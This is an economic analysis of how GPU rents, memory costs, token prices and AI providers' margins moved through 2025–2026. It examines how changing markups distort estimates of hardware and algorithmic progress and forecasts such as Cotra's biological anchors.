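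List prices then rose too. Nebius, an AI cloud company, charged $2.95 an hour for an on-demand H100 until May 2026, when it raised the price to $3.85, according to Ludwig (2026), in *Nebius-Aktie springt hoch*. It raised the price again to $4.50 from 1 October, a total increase of 53%, according to a message to customers reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). CoreWeave, a larger rival, raised prices by about 25% across its products in July. It then raised them by another 10%, according to a report in The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Hits 17-Month Low Before Reversing Losses* (2026).

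In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated, using data from the index publisher Ornn, that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Rents for the newer H200 and B200 had risen 160% and 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Rents for the newest chips then fell. The startup Liquid Compute's index for the B300 dropped from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in November, still far above $4.55 a year earlier. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in The Business Times, links the drop to new US restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Asian datacenters that had planned to serve Chinese customers were trying to find American ones. On this account, a change in export rules lowered the chip's rent without affecting what it costs to make or run.

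Rents in some private deals fell much further. In a report by The Information, relayed in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Another buyer reported a discount of up to 20% from October's average. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. In early December, SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all described rents as relatively stable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. Their data come mostly from specialised AI clouds like Nebius and cover less of the business of the big general-purpose clouds, which account for most demand.

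### Why rental indexes disagree

Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year contract prices rose by 38% while SemiAnalysis's composite index fell by 1%. They differ largely because cloud companies keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods while the share of chips in use rises and falls. If a provider keeps its price at $2.60 while usage rises from 60% to 100%, it earns two thirds more per installed chip, but the price series stays flat. Prices also remain posted when no chips are left to rent. SemiAnalysis says on-demand prices often change only after contract prices do, and that contracts account for most rentals by value.

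The composite is stable partly because it gives the big clouds more weight than the specialised ones, rejects implausible jumps, carries old prices forward when a source is missing, and phases in new survey results gradually.

Spot prices, which apply to capacity available immediately, have the opposite problem of being too volatile. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that Ornn's prices for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter of 2026, while contract prices were rising. In May, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide that favours the competing index from Silicon Data, reports that Silicon Data's index rose steadily to $2.64 over the same period. The two indexes ended within a cent of each other, but an analyst who used Ornn's May peak would have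 overestimated the rent by about a fifth.

The B200 price series even moved in opposite directions. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026) shows listed spot prices falling from $6.66 to $5.88 between mid-March and mid-April, and suggests that buyers had moved to contracts, which would weaken demand for the remaining listings even as the overall market tightened. SemiAnalysis's composite was $3.68 in April. The highest of these three April values is 60% above the lowest, so a trend that switches from one publisher to another can show a large jump that never happened.

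Most publishers also have a commercial interest in the market they measure. S&P Global Energy, whose parent company has long sold commodity price data, began publishing daily GPU rental prices in late 2026.

| Publisher | What it measures | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Contract prices from a monthly survey of over 100 buyers and sellers; an hourly composite | Data and research subscriptions; it also helps AI labs find GPUs to rent |
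| Silicon Data | Daily rents for several chips | Price data, forecasts and hardware benchmarks |
| Ornn | Hourly rents, which Tunguz describes as marketplace data | Compute price data |
| Liquid Compute | Rents at more than 200 AI cloud companies | It is building an exchange for trading compute |
| S&P Global Energy | On-demand and interruptible rents in the United States | Price data and market news |
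| Nebius | Its own list prices | GPU rentals |

None of this shows that the figures are wrong. SemiAnalysis checks its survey against actual transactions, including some it arranges itself, so it sees prices that never appear online. But outsiders can't verify those prices, and the firm's customers include investors who bet on the companies involved. Its claim of a shortage in early 2026 is more convincing because Nebius and CoreWeave later raised prices publicly.

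### The memory shortage and server prices

Memory became scarce during the same months. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5 in the first quarter of 2026. By May, it estimated that memory prices had risen sixfold over the past year.

SemiAnalysis also claims that server makers raised AI server prices by significantly more than their component costs rose, to protect their margins against further cost increases. It doesn't publish the server prices behind this claim. If it is right, part of the price increase was extra margin. The higher prices also made new clusters less profitable, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned their plans. Fewer new chips reached the rental market, so the owners of existing chips could charge more.

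Nvidia's own prices were also due to rise. The company had told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027, because of memory costs, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg report cited in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari 2026), a post on the website of the compute seller Akash.

That explanation is hard to judge, because the announced increase could be consistent with a higher, lower or unchanged margin for Nvidia. At the 2025 price of $37,000 for a B200 sold in a GB200, a 15% increase is about $5,500. Epoch AI estimated that the chip's high-bandwidth memory cost Nvidia $2,900. If Nvidia passed on only the extra dollars it paid, the memory's cost would have to almost triple to explain the whole increase. If Nvidia instead kept its price at 5.8 times production cost, a rise of a third in the memory's cost would be enough.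 Both figures are rough, and would be lower if they counted the large amount of ordinary memory in servers.

### Scarcity rents, lasting margins and real costs

A scarcity rent is the part of a price that exists only because supply can't expand quickly enough to meet demand. It disappears when new capacity arrives or demand weakens. A lasting margin, like much of Nvidia's, survives because competitors can't easily enter the market. A rise in resource cost means that supplying the same product takes more labour, materials or energy, which would raise the price even under perfect competition.

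An invented breakdown of the rise in the H100's hourly rent from $1.70 to $2.40 shows how these can overlap. Suppose the price of a new server rises by $5,000 per GPU, with half covering more expensive memory and half widening the server maker's margin. By the rent formula, a cloud company buying that server needs to charge about $0.21 more per hour, so the remaining $0.49 of the $0.70 rise is extra income for it. A cloud company that bought its H100s two years earlier keeps the whole $0.70, because it paid the old price. If memory makers use no more labour or materials than before, none of the $0.70 reflects a higher resource cost.

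CoreWeave attributed its 25% price increase in July to demand, not to higher component costs. Its finance chief said the company was passing those costs on in addition to the 25%.

Cloud companies seem less likely than Nvidia to sustain their margins, since hundreds of them compete with similar chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the four- to five-year contracts AI labs use to secure very large clusters typically give the cloud company an annual return in the teens. That is modest for companies that borrow at high rates, and yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds exceeded 15% in October 2026. The largest buyers may therefore have paid much less of the scarcity rent than someone renting 64 GPUs at short notice.

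The November price cuts support the view that part of the increase was temporary. SpaceX, which rents out its spare capacity, lowered its spot price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis report relayed in IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). It was offering other capacity for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That lower price might mean that buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease by then, but it could also reflect older chips or larger orders.

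Prices for contracts of different lengths also indicate how buyers and sellers expect rents to change. If they expected rents to fall by 21% a year, a five-year fixed-price contract should cost about a third less per hour than a one-year contract. In October 2026, a provider in east China quoted the equivalent of 14.58 yuan per H100-hour for five years. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* compares this with a one-year quote from another region that was only 3.6% higher. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) used Silicon Data's figures to report that long contracts sometimes cost more than on-demand use, because some customers were so anxious to secure capacity. These prices suggest that the parties expected rents to stay high for years. The Chinese quotes may be a special case, since export restrictions limit the supply of chips there.

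### How the dates change the trend

The measured trend in H100 rents depends heavily on the dates chosen. The following rates all come from SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices.

| Start | End | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 ($3.05) | October 2025 ($1.70) | −21% |
| First half of 2023 ($3.05) | April 2026 ($2.40) | −8% |
| Second quarter of 2024 ($2.35) | March 2026 ($2.35) | 0% |
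| October 2025 ($1.70) | April 2026 ($2.40) | +99% |

The slope of a regression line also depends on which months are included. A line fitted to the monthly midpoints from July to December 2025 falls by about 13% a year. Adding the next four months turns this into a rise of about 48% a year.

Whether Silicon Data's index has risen or fallen also depends on the starting date. Crosley gives values of $3.06 for September 2024 and $2.36 for June 2025. The index was at $2.64 in late May 2026, which is 14% below its September 2024 value and 12% above its June 2025 value.

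An H100's performance is fixed, so its performance per dollar of rent varies inversely with its rent. From early 2023 to October 2025, this measure grew by about 26% a year, close to the 30% that Epoch AI found for new chips. Competition from better chips pushes down the rent of old ones, which explains part of the resemblance. But a forecaster who treated the H100's falling rent as independent confirmation of hardware progress would count the same progress twice, and would also count any easing of the shortage as progress. From October 2025 to April 2026, rising rent reduced the H100's performance per dollar of rent by 29%.

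### Comparing rents across generations

To measure progress between chip generations, a forecaster needs the rental prices of at least two chips, preferably from the same seller on the same day. Nebius's list prices meet this condition.

| On-demand price per hour | Until September 2026 | From October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
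| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

Assuming a B200 does 2.5 times as many calculations as an H200, it offered 1.57 times as much performance per dollar of rent before the increase and 1.59 times as much after it. The ratio barely changed because the shortage raised both chips' rents by about a fifth. Per dollar of purchase price, the B200 offered 1.78 times as much performance as the H200 in 2025.

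This method works only if both chips are equally scarce. According to Ornn's data, reported by Tunguz, renting a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than renting an H200 in early March 2026 and $1.80 more in late April. The B200's advantage in performance per dollar of rent therefore shrank from 2.2 times to 1.6 times in six weeks, although neither chip changed.

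## What token prices reveal about algorithms, hardware and competition

Model providers charge for tokens, but their customers want a finished task, such as an answered question or a repaired program. The price of a task is

price per task = tokens per task × (rent per chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour) × markup.

Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question, and a chip that rents for $2 an hour produces a million tokens in that time. The answer costs the provider $0.004. At a gross margin of 50%, the provider charges twice its cost (a markup of 2), so the customer pays $0.008.

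Better algorithms can lower this price by letting a smaller model give the same answer, by reaching the answer in fewer tokens, or by letting one chip serve more customers at once. Cheaper hardware lowers the rent for a given amount of computation. Competition can push the markup down towards 1, and a provider whose investors cover its losses can set it below 1. If the provider in the example cut its markup from 2 to 0.5, the price would fall to a quarter of its original level without any technical progress. Outsiders see only the price, so they have to infer how much each cause contributed.

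### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Most analysts start from Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score on each of several benchmarks, or standard tests. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts this range into halving times of 1.2 to 3.8 months. The post's own data, from two sets of coding tests, give a halving time of about two months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the fall to more competition and large gains in efficiency, but doesn't say how much each contributed. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

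Part of the spread comes from the choice of score. Prices fall fastest for scores that only the best models can reach. When a single company sells a model at that level, it can charge a high markup, which shrinks as rivals catch up. Competition may therefore contribute most to the steepest declines, although faster technical progress at the top could also explain them.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson measured the price of running a whole test. They took the lowest available token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks models' prices and performance. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's test runs. By this measure, a model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers can be expensive even if its tokens are cheap.

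The researchers fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ t,

where s is the share of questions a model answers correctly and t is the time in years. The middle term stretches the ends of the scale, so a step from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. The coefficient β₂ shows how the price of a given score changes over time. If it is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

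Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier. They dropped a model if an earlier one scored higher at a lower price, because a buyer who cared about price would have no reason to choose it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among frontier models and 3.8-fold among all models. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year among frontier models and 7.0-fold among all models. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the frontier estimate is 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points and has a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32, where a factor below 1 would mean that the price rose.

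The researchers also sorted the models into groups by score. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

### Splitting the fall into competition, hardware and algorithms

*The Price of Progress* uses open-weight models to separate the effect of competition on prices from the effect of technology. Any company can run an open-weight model and sell its output, so hosts can charge little more than the computation costs them. The researchers therefore attribute the decline in open-weight prices mostly to technical progress. Only the developer or its chosen partners can sell a closed model, and the researchers attribute any additional decline in closed-model prices to thinner margins. They then divide the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware and attribute the remainder to algorithms.

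The researchers describe comparing closed models with open ones, but their tables give results for all models together and for open models alone. Readers can reconstruct the split between closed and open models from those results. Brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

| Yearly fall in price, as a factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
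| Open-weight frontier models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Competition (first row divided by second) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (second row divided by hardware) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |

The last three rows multiply to give the first. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on GPQA-Diamond and 48% on AIME, while competition accounts for 9% and 37%.

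The two estimates for algorithms agree closely, but those for competition don't. The intervals that the competition estimates are based on also overlap almost completely. If the trends for all models and for open models were statistically independent, the 90% interval for the competition factor would run from about 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.8 to 8.2 on AIME. The true intervals are probably narrower because the two samples share many models. Even so, the data are consistent with competition having had no effect, or with margins having widened.

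### Does the split hold up?

The hardware factor contains a small mistake. An appendix to *The Price of Progress* states that the cost of a given level of chip performance has dropped by 30% a year, which implies a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI article it cites gives 30% as the yearly improvement in performance *per dollar*, which implies a factor of 1.3 and a yearly cost reduction of 23%. Correcting the factor raises the contribution of algorithms to 3.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.6 on AIME.

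The hardware factor is itself a price trend, so it includes any change in Nvidia's margin. This doesn't distort the estimate for algorithms, because a host has to pay Nvidia's price however much of it is margin. But competition among chip makers would also raise the hardware factor, so it doesn't measure engineering alone.

Many hosts also rent their chips. When rents fall faster than the hardware factor allows for, the method attributes the extra decline to better algorithms. The table shows how much algorithms contribute under different hardware assumptions. The rental rows use SemiAnalysis's H100 figures from the second quarter of 2024 to October 2025, roughly the study period.

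| Measure of hardware | Yearly factor | Algorithms, GPQA-Diamond | Algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Corrected Epoch AI trend | 1.30 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI's spending-weighted trend | 1.49 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| H100 rent, one-year contracts | 1.26 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| H100 rent, composite index | 1.44 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

These choices change the result by less than a fifth. But the study's dates happen to exclude the six months after October 2025, when H100 contract rents rose sharply. The same method would have considerably understated algorithmic progress in those months.

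Restricting the analysis to frontier models matters far more. With all open-weight models and the corrected hardware factor, the contribution of algorithms falls to a factor of 2.0 on AIME and 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond, and the latter would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Competition would then account for a factor of about 3 on GPQA-Diamond instead of 1.15. The researchers say the decline is slower among all models because developers design many of them for other purposes, such as speed, which the test doesn't reward.

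That is reasonable, but the filter can also create a downward trend itself. Most early models pass it because they have few predecessors, while later ones pass only if they are unusually cheap or unusually good. If companies released ten equally capable models each month at random prices around an unchanging average, the filter would keep many of the early ones and afterwards only those that set a new record low price. A line through the remaining models would then slope downwards. The best available price would really have fallen, but without any new invention.

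Other choices by the researchers also make the data more likely to show a decline. They removed price increases, which they say usually occur when a cheap host stops supporting an old model, and they used the cheapest host's price at each date. As more hosts enter the market, the lowest price tends to fall even if the typical host's price doesn't. The researchers also removed free offers as likely promotions, but prices above zero and below cost remain in the data.

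Open-weight models are an imperfect control for competition. Their hosts can earn more when demand is strong. *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), reported that margins at hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten were widening in early 2026. The technical gap between open and closed models can also change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one on a popular leaderboard grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. If closed models were improving faster, *The Price of Progress* would have counted part of their extra progress as competition.

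Closed models pose another problem because their developers seldom change a price after launch. The researchers found only one such change in their data. If serving costs fall while the price stays fixed, the company's margin on the model grows. As with Intel's later processors, the fall in costs appears in the company's prices only when it launches its next product, so the measured trend depends on a small number of launch decisions.

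### Token prices without a fixed score

Two other studies from 2026 find much slower declines. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from GPT-3 in 2020 to models released in early 2026, sorted the models into three tiers and fitted an exponential curve to the input price in each. The price halved every 1.1 years among economy models, every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones and every 3.6 years among flagships.

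The curves fit poorly. Time explains 19% of the variation in the economy tier, 31% in the mid tier and 3% among flagships. The tiers are a larger problem because Du defines them mainly by price, with flagships costing more than $5 per million input tokens and economy models less than $0.50. If a flagship's successor costs $2, the successor falls outside the flagship tier, and the tier's curve misses the price cut. The curves also don't hold performance constant, so they are weak evidence of how cheap a given capability has become.

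Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model at $0.14. He describes it as a shift from declines driven by technology to declines driven by competition. In a separate analysis, he measures how much the best combination of price and quality improved, and finds a fourfold advance in "technology" during 2024. But price is the only input to that analysis, so a price war would register as a technical advance. Du has in effect explained the same price cuts in two different ways. His finding that hardware contributed −0.9% of the reduction in cost is also hard to reconcile with chips whose performance per dollar improves by 30% or more a year.

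In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted for quality more carefully. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a single capability score for each model, estimated from 64 benchmarks. He used hedonic regression, the method economists applied to Intel's processors, to track the price of a given level of capability from January 2025 to July 2026.

His main estimate is that the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that follows each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when important models entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall.

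Zhu's result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the gaps between their capability scores. The estimated yearly fall is 1.7-fold to 2.4-fold with all ten benchmarks and 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold without the six, depending on how he treats errors in the scores.

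| Study | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a test at a fixed score, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhu | Posted price per token at a fixed capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
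| Du | List price per token by tier, not adjusted for quality | 2020 to early 2026 | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

The use of frontier models explains only part of the gap between the estimates in Zhu and *The Price of Progress*. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell 1.6-fold a year for one level and 2.3-fold for a higher one, still well below 5-fold. The period covered doesn't clearly explain the rest. These estimates leave out 2024, a year of steep price cuts, but a version of Zhu's index that goes back to February 2024 fell even more slowly, by about 1.3-fold a year, with an interval that includes no change. The sample seems to matter more. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a version of the index fell 7-fold when Zhu counted every model equally and 22-fold when he weighted models by the number of tokens customers bought. Buyers on that marketplace,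 at least, seem to have switched quickly to models that offered better value.

### From price per token to price per task

A lower token price doesn't guarantee a cheaper task, because newer models often use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* accounts for this and still finds that the price of reaching a fixed score fell quickly. But the price of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers reached higher scores with larger models and longer reasoning.

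Zhu also tried to calculate a quality-adjusted price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against a decline, because Artificial Analysis had measured models' token use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. His data also include only 14 of the 87 frontier models in a separate Epoch AI study that found a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of tasks. Du doesn't calculate a price per task, although he notes that reasoning models use far more tokens than others.

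How much progress depends on spending more per task seems to vary with the kind of task. *The Price of Progress* finds that the yearly improvement in GPQA-Diamond scores is about half as large when its regression holds the cost of running the test constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the length of tasks that models can complete for less than a set fraction of what a human would charge. It found that this length has grown just as fast as the length of tasks they can complete without a cost limit.

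List prices can also be far from what customers pay. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Zhu assumes three tokens read for each one written, which gives an average of $10 per million. But an AI agent working on a long task rereads the same material many times, and Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million for tokens it has stored from an earlier step. At SemiAnalysis, agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and more than 90% of what they read comes from storage. Nishball and colleagues estimate that SemiAnalysis therefore pays an average of $0.99 per million tokens, about a tenth of Zhu's figure. As agents account for more of the market, the average price paid can fall steeply even if every list price stays the same.

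### Measuring efficiency without prices

Energy use and speed can show technical progress directly, because sellers' margins don't affect them. *The Price of Progress* cites *Intelligence per watt* by Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), which divides the accuracy of models by the power they consume. With hardware held constant, this ratio rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025.

The researchers consider this similar to their own estimate that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year, but 3.1-fold is the total for the whole period. If that period lasted two years, the yearly rate was only about 1.8-fold. A rate of 3.2-fold a year would compound to about 10-fold over two years.

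The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that prices exaggerate progress. *Intelligence per watt* covers models that run on local devices and divides their accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, by the power they use. If a new model doubles accuracy at the same power, the ratio only doubles, even if a much smaller model could now match the old accuracy with a tenth of the power. The ratio therefore probably understates how much cheaper it has become to reach a fixed score.

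Software improvements can cut a host's costs by an order of magnitude without a better model or a cheaper chip. Nishball and colleagues report serving speeds for the same Nvidia B300 chips running the same open-weight model, DeepSeek R1. Without three recent software techniques, each chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second. Spreading the model across many chips and separating the reading of prompts from the writing of answers raised this to about 8,000. Predicting several tokens at a time raised it to about 14,000. These results compare good software with basic software on a given date, so they don't provide a yearly rate of improvement.

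The same tests suggest that the usual hardware trend misses much of what new chips contribute. In its best configuration, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the H100 using the same number format. It costs about 70% more to own and run, so it produces about 10 times as many tokens per dollar. Epoch AI's price-performance series, which counts peak calculations and ignores memory and communication between chips, shows a gain of only 2.3 times.

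In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for 8-bit calculations had grown 2.6-fold. Agent capacity therefore grew 1.8 times as much as the calculation count implied. If the same correction had applied during the period covered by *The Price of Progress*, the hardware factor would have been about 2.3 instead of 1.3, and the algorithm factor 2.0 instead of 3.5. The correction was probably smaller then, because few hosts had Blackwell systems before late 2025, but part of what the study attributes to algorithms may still have come from better chips.

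### Which way model providers' margins moved

If competition had forced token prices down faster than costs, providers' margins should have shrunk. The best evidence on margins comes from the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Older figures come from leaks and analysts' estimates.

The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* relays a November 2025 report by The Information, based on leaked figures. In 2024, Anthropic's gross margin on paying users was −94%, meaning it spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar of revenue. The company expected a margin of 50% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates later margins from the share offering documents.

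| Anthropic | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | Leak |
| First half of 2025 | 12% | Filing |
| First half of 2026 | 85% | Filing |

Analysts who wrote before the filing mostly underestimated the change. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues estimated that the margin on serving models had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

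Anthropic's revenue was 1.14 times what it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 6.8 times a year later, a 6-fold increase in markup. This increase depends on how Anthropic divides its computing bill between customers and research, which it doesn't disclose. Total spending on computing doesn't depend on that division, and it fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If customers had used a constant share of Anthropic's computing, the markup would have grown 3.7-fold.

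Either way, Anthropic's costs fell faster than its prices. If the price of a given capability fell 2-fold in that year, a 3.7-fold rise in the markup would mean that the cost of serving it fell more than 7-fold. The leaked figure for 2024 suggests that the markup was already rising during the period covered by *The Price of Progress*, from about 0.5 in 2024 to 1.1 in early 2025. Anthropic's "competition" factor should therefore have been below 1 in those months, because the company was withdrawing a subsidy. The study's factors of 1.15 and 2.5 can only be right for the industry as a whole if other providers cut their margins sharply.

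Competition did increase by other measures. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. But more competitors don't necessarily reduce margins when demand exceeds everyone's capacity.

Nishball and colleagues attribute most of the rise in Anthropic's margin to better software and Blackwell chips, which made production cheaper by raising the number of tokens per chip. In November 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the previous Opus price, and Nishball and colleagues believe its margin on Opus tokens still rose. If so, the cost of producing those tokens fell by more than two thirds. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 had reduced the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If its margins did hold, Anthropic's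 production costs fell along with its prices.

Part of the margin came from using capacity more fully. Anthropic orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its bill didn't rise when demand surged. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. As with Intel's average cost per chip, some of the apparent fall in Anthropic's costs comes from spreading the same expenses over more sales.

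The effect partly reversed in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic returned to an operating loss on revenue of $17 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, it had bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Revenue per dollar of computing fell to about $1.70. That computing includes research, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall affected the gross margin.

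Gross margin leaves out the cost of developing models, which lose their commercial value quickly. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep paying for research just to maintain its sales. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of this research spending as a cost of sales would lower the margin for the first half of 2026 to about 55.5%, though the choice of half is arbitrary and meant only as an illustration.

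Less is known about OpenAI. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. These costs include research as well as serving customers, so the loss is compatible with OpenAI either subsidizing its tokens or earning a healthy gross margin on them.

The rise in Anthropic's margin also leaves room for a large price cut. If its gross margin fell from 85% to 50%, the price of the same output would drop 3.3-fold, as much as *The Price of Progress* attributes to a year of better algorithms. Anthropic could make a cut that large only if it spent a smaller share of its revenue on research, or if its investors again agreed to cover the difference.

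## How the error carries into AI forecasts

A change in markups affects a forecast only where a price enters the calculation. In many forecasts, that happens in a single step:

computation = spending × price-performance.

An interactive model from Epoch AI works this way, with adjustable inputs for investment in training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the amount of computation a transformative model needs. Other forecasters use prices to estimate what research achieves or to put a dollar figure on computation, and some don't use prices at all.

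### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast that converts budgets into computation is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation.

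According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so price-performance grows by 32% a year. Cotra also assumes that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that spending on such runs doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Spending then grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year, so almost all further growth in the computation a developer can buy comes from lower prices.

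Cotra based her forecast only partly on past prices. She also expected a gain of about 3-fold from chips that move data more efficiently and another 2-fold from shorter number formats. She gave some weight to an older, faster trend and to new technologies such as optical computing. Correcting the historical trend for markups would therefore change only part of her estimate. She considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the numbers in her report.

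Cotra based her starting level on a rental price of about $1 an hour for Nvidia's V100 chip. In 2022 she revised it for three reasons. The newer A100 was 2 to 3 times as powerful, developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third, and big companies paid only a third to half of the rental price she had used. Together these changes raise computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13.5. The discount for big companies involves no technical progress, yet at the rate she assumes, it equals two and a half to four years of falling prices. In the same update, she moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040.

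Hadshar compares these figures with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Its participants were 89 experts on risks to humanity and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, less than a fifth of Cotra's revised figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar attributes most of the gap to the fact that the tournament asked for a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra used what big companies pay. Forecasters who expect the same chips can therefore give very different prices for computation.

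### Research spending in Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built on Cotra's approach in a report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He simulates software research, hardware research and growing training budgets to estimate how quickly AI will gain new abilities. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a feedback loop in which better AI automates more tasks, speeds up hardware progress and makes computation cheaper, leading to still better AI.

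In this model, hardware progress depends on cumulative research spending. The basic relationship resembles an experience curve:

H = H₁ (R / R₁)^r.

H is the performance a dollar buys, R is all research spending to date, and r is the return to research. Each doubling of R multiplies H by 2^r. If a forecaster estimates r from prices, changing markups bias the estimate, just as they bias an estimated learning rate. The estimate equals the true r minus the growth rate of markups divided by the growth rate of R.

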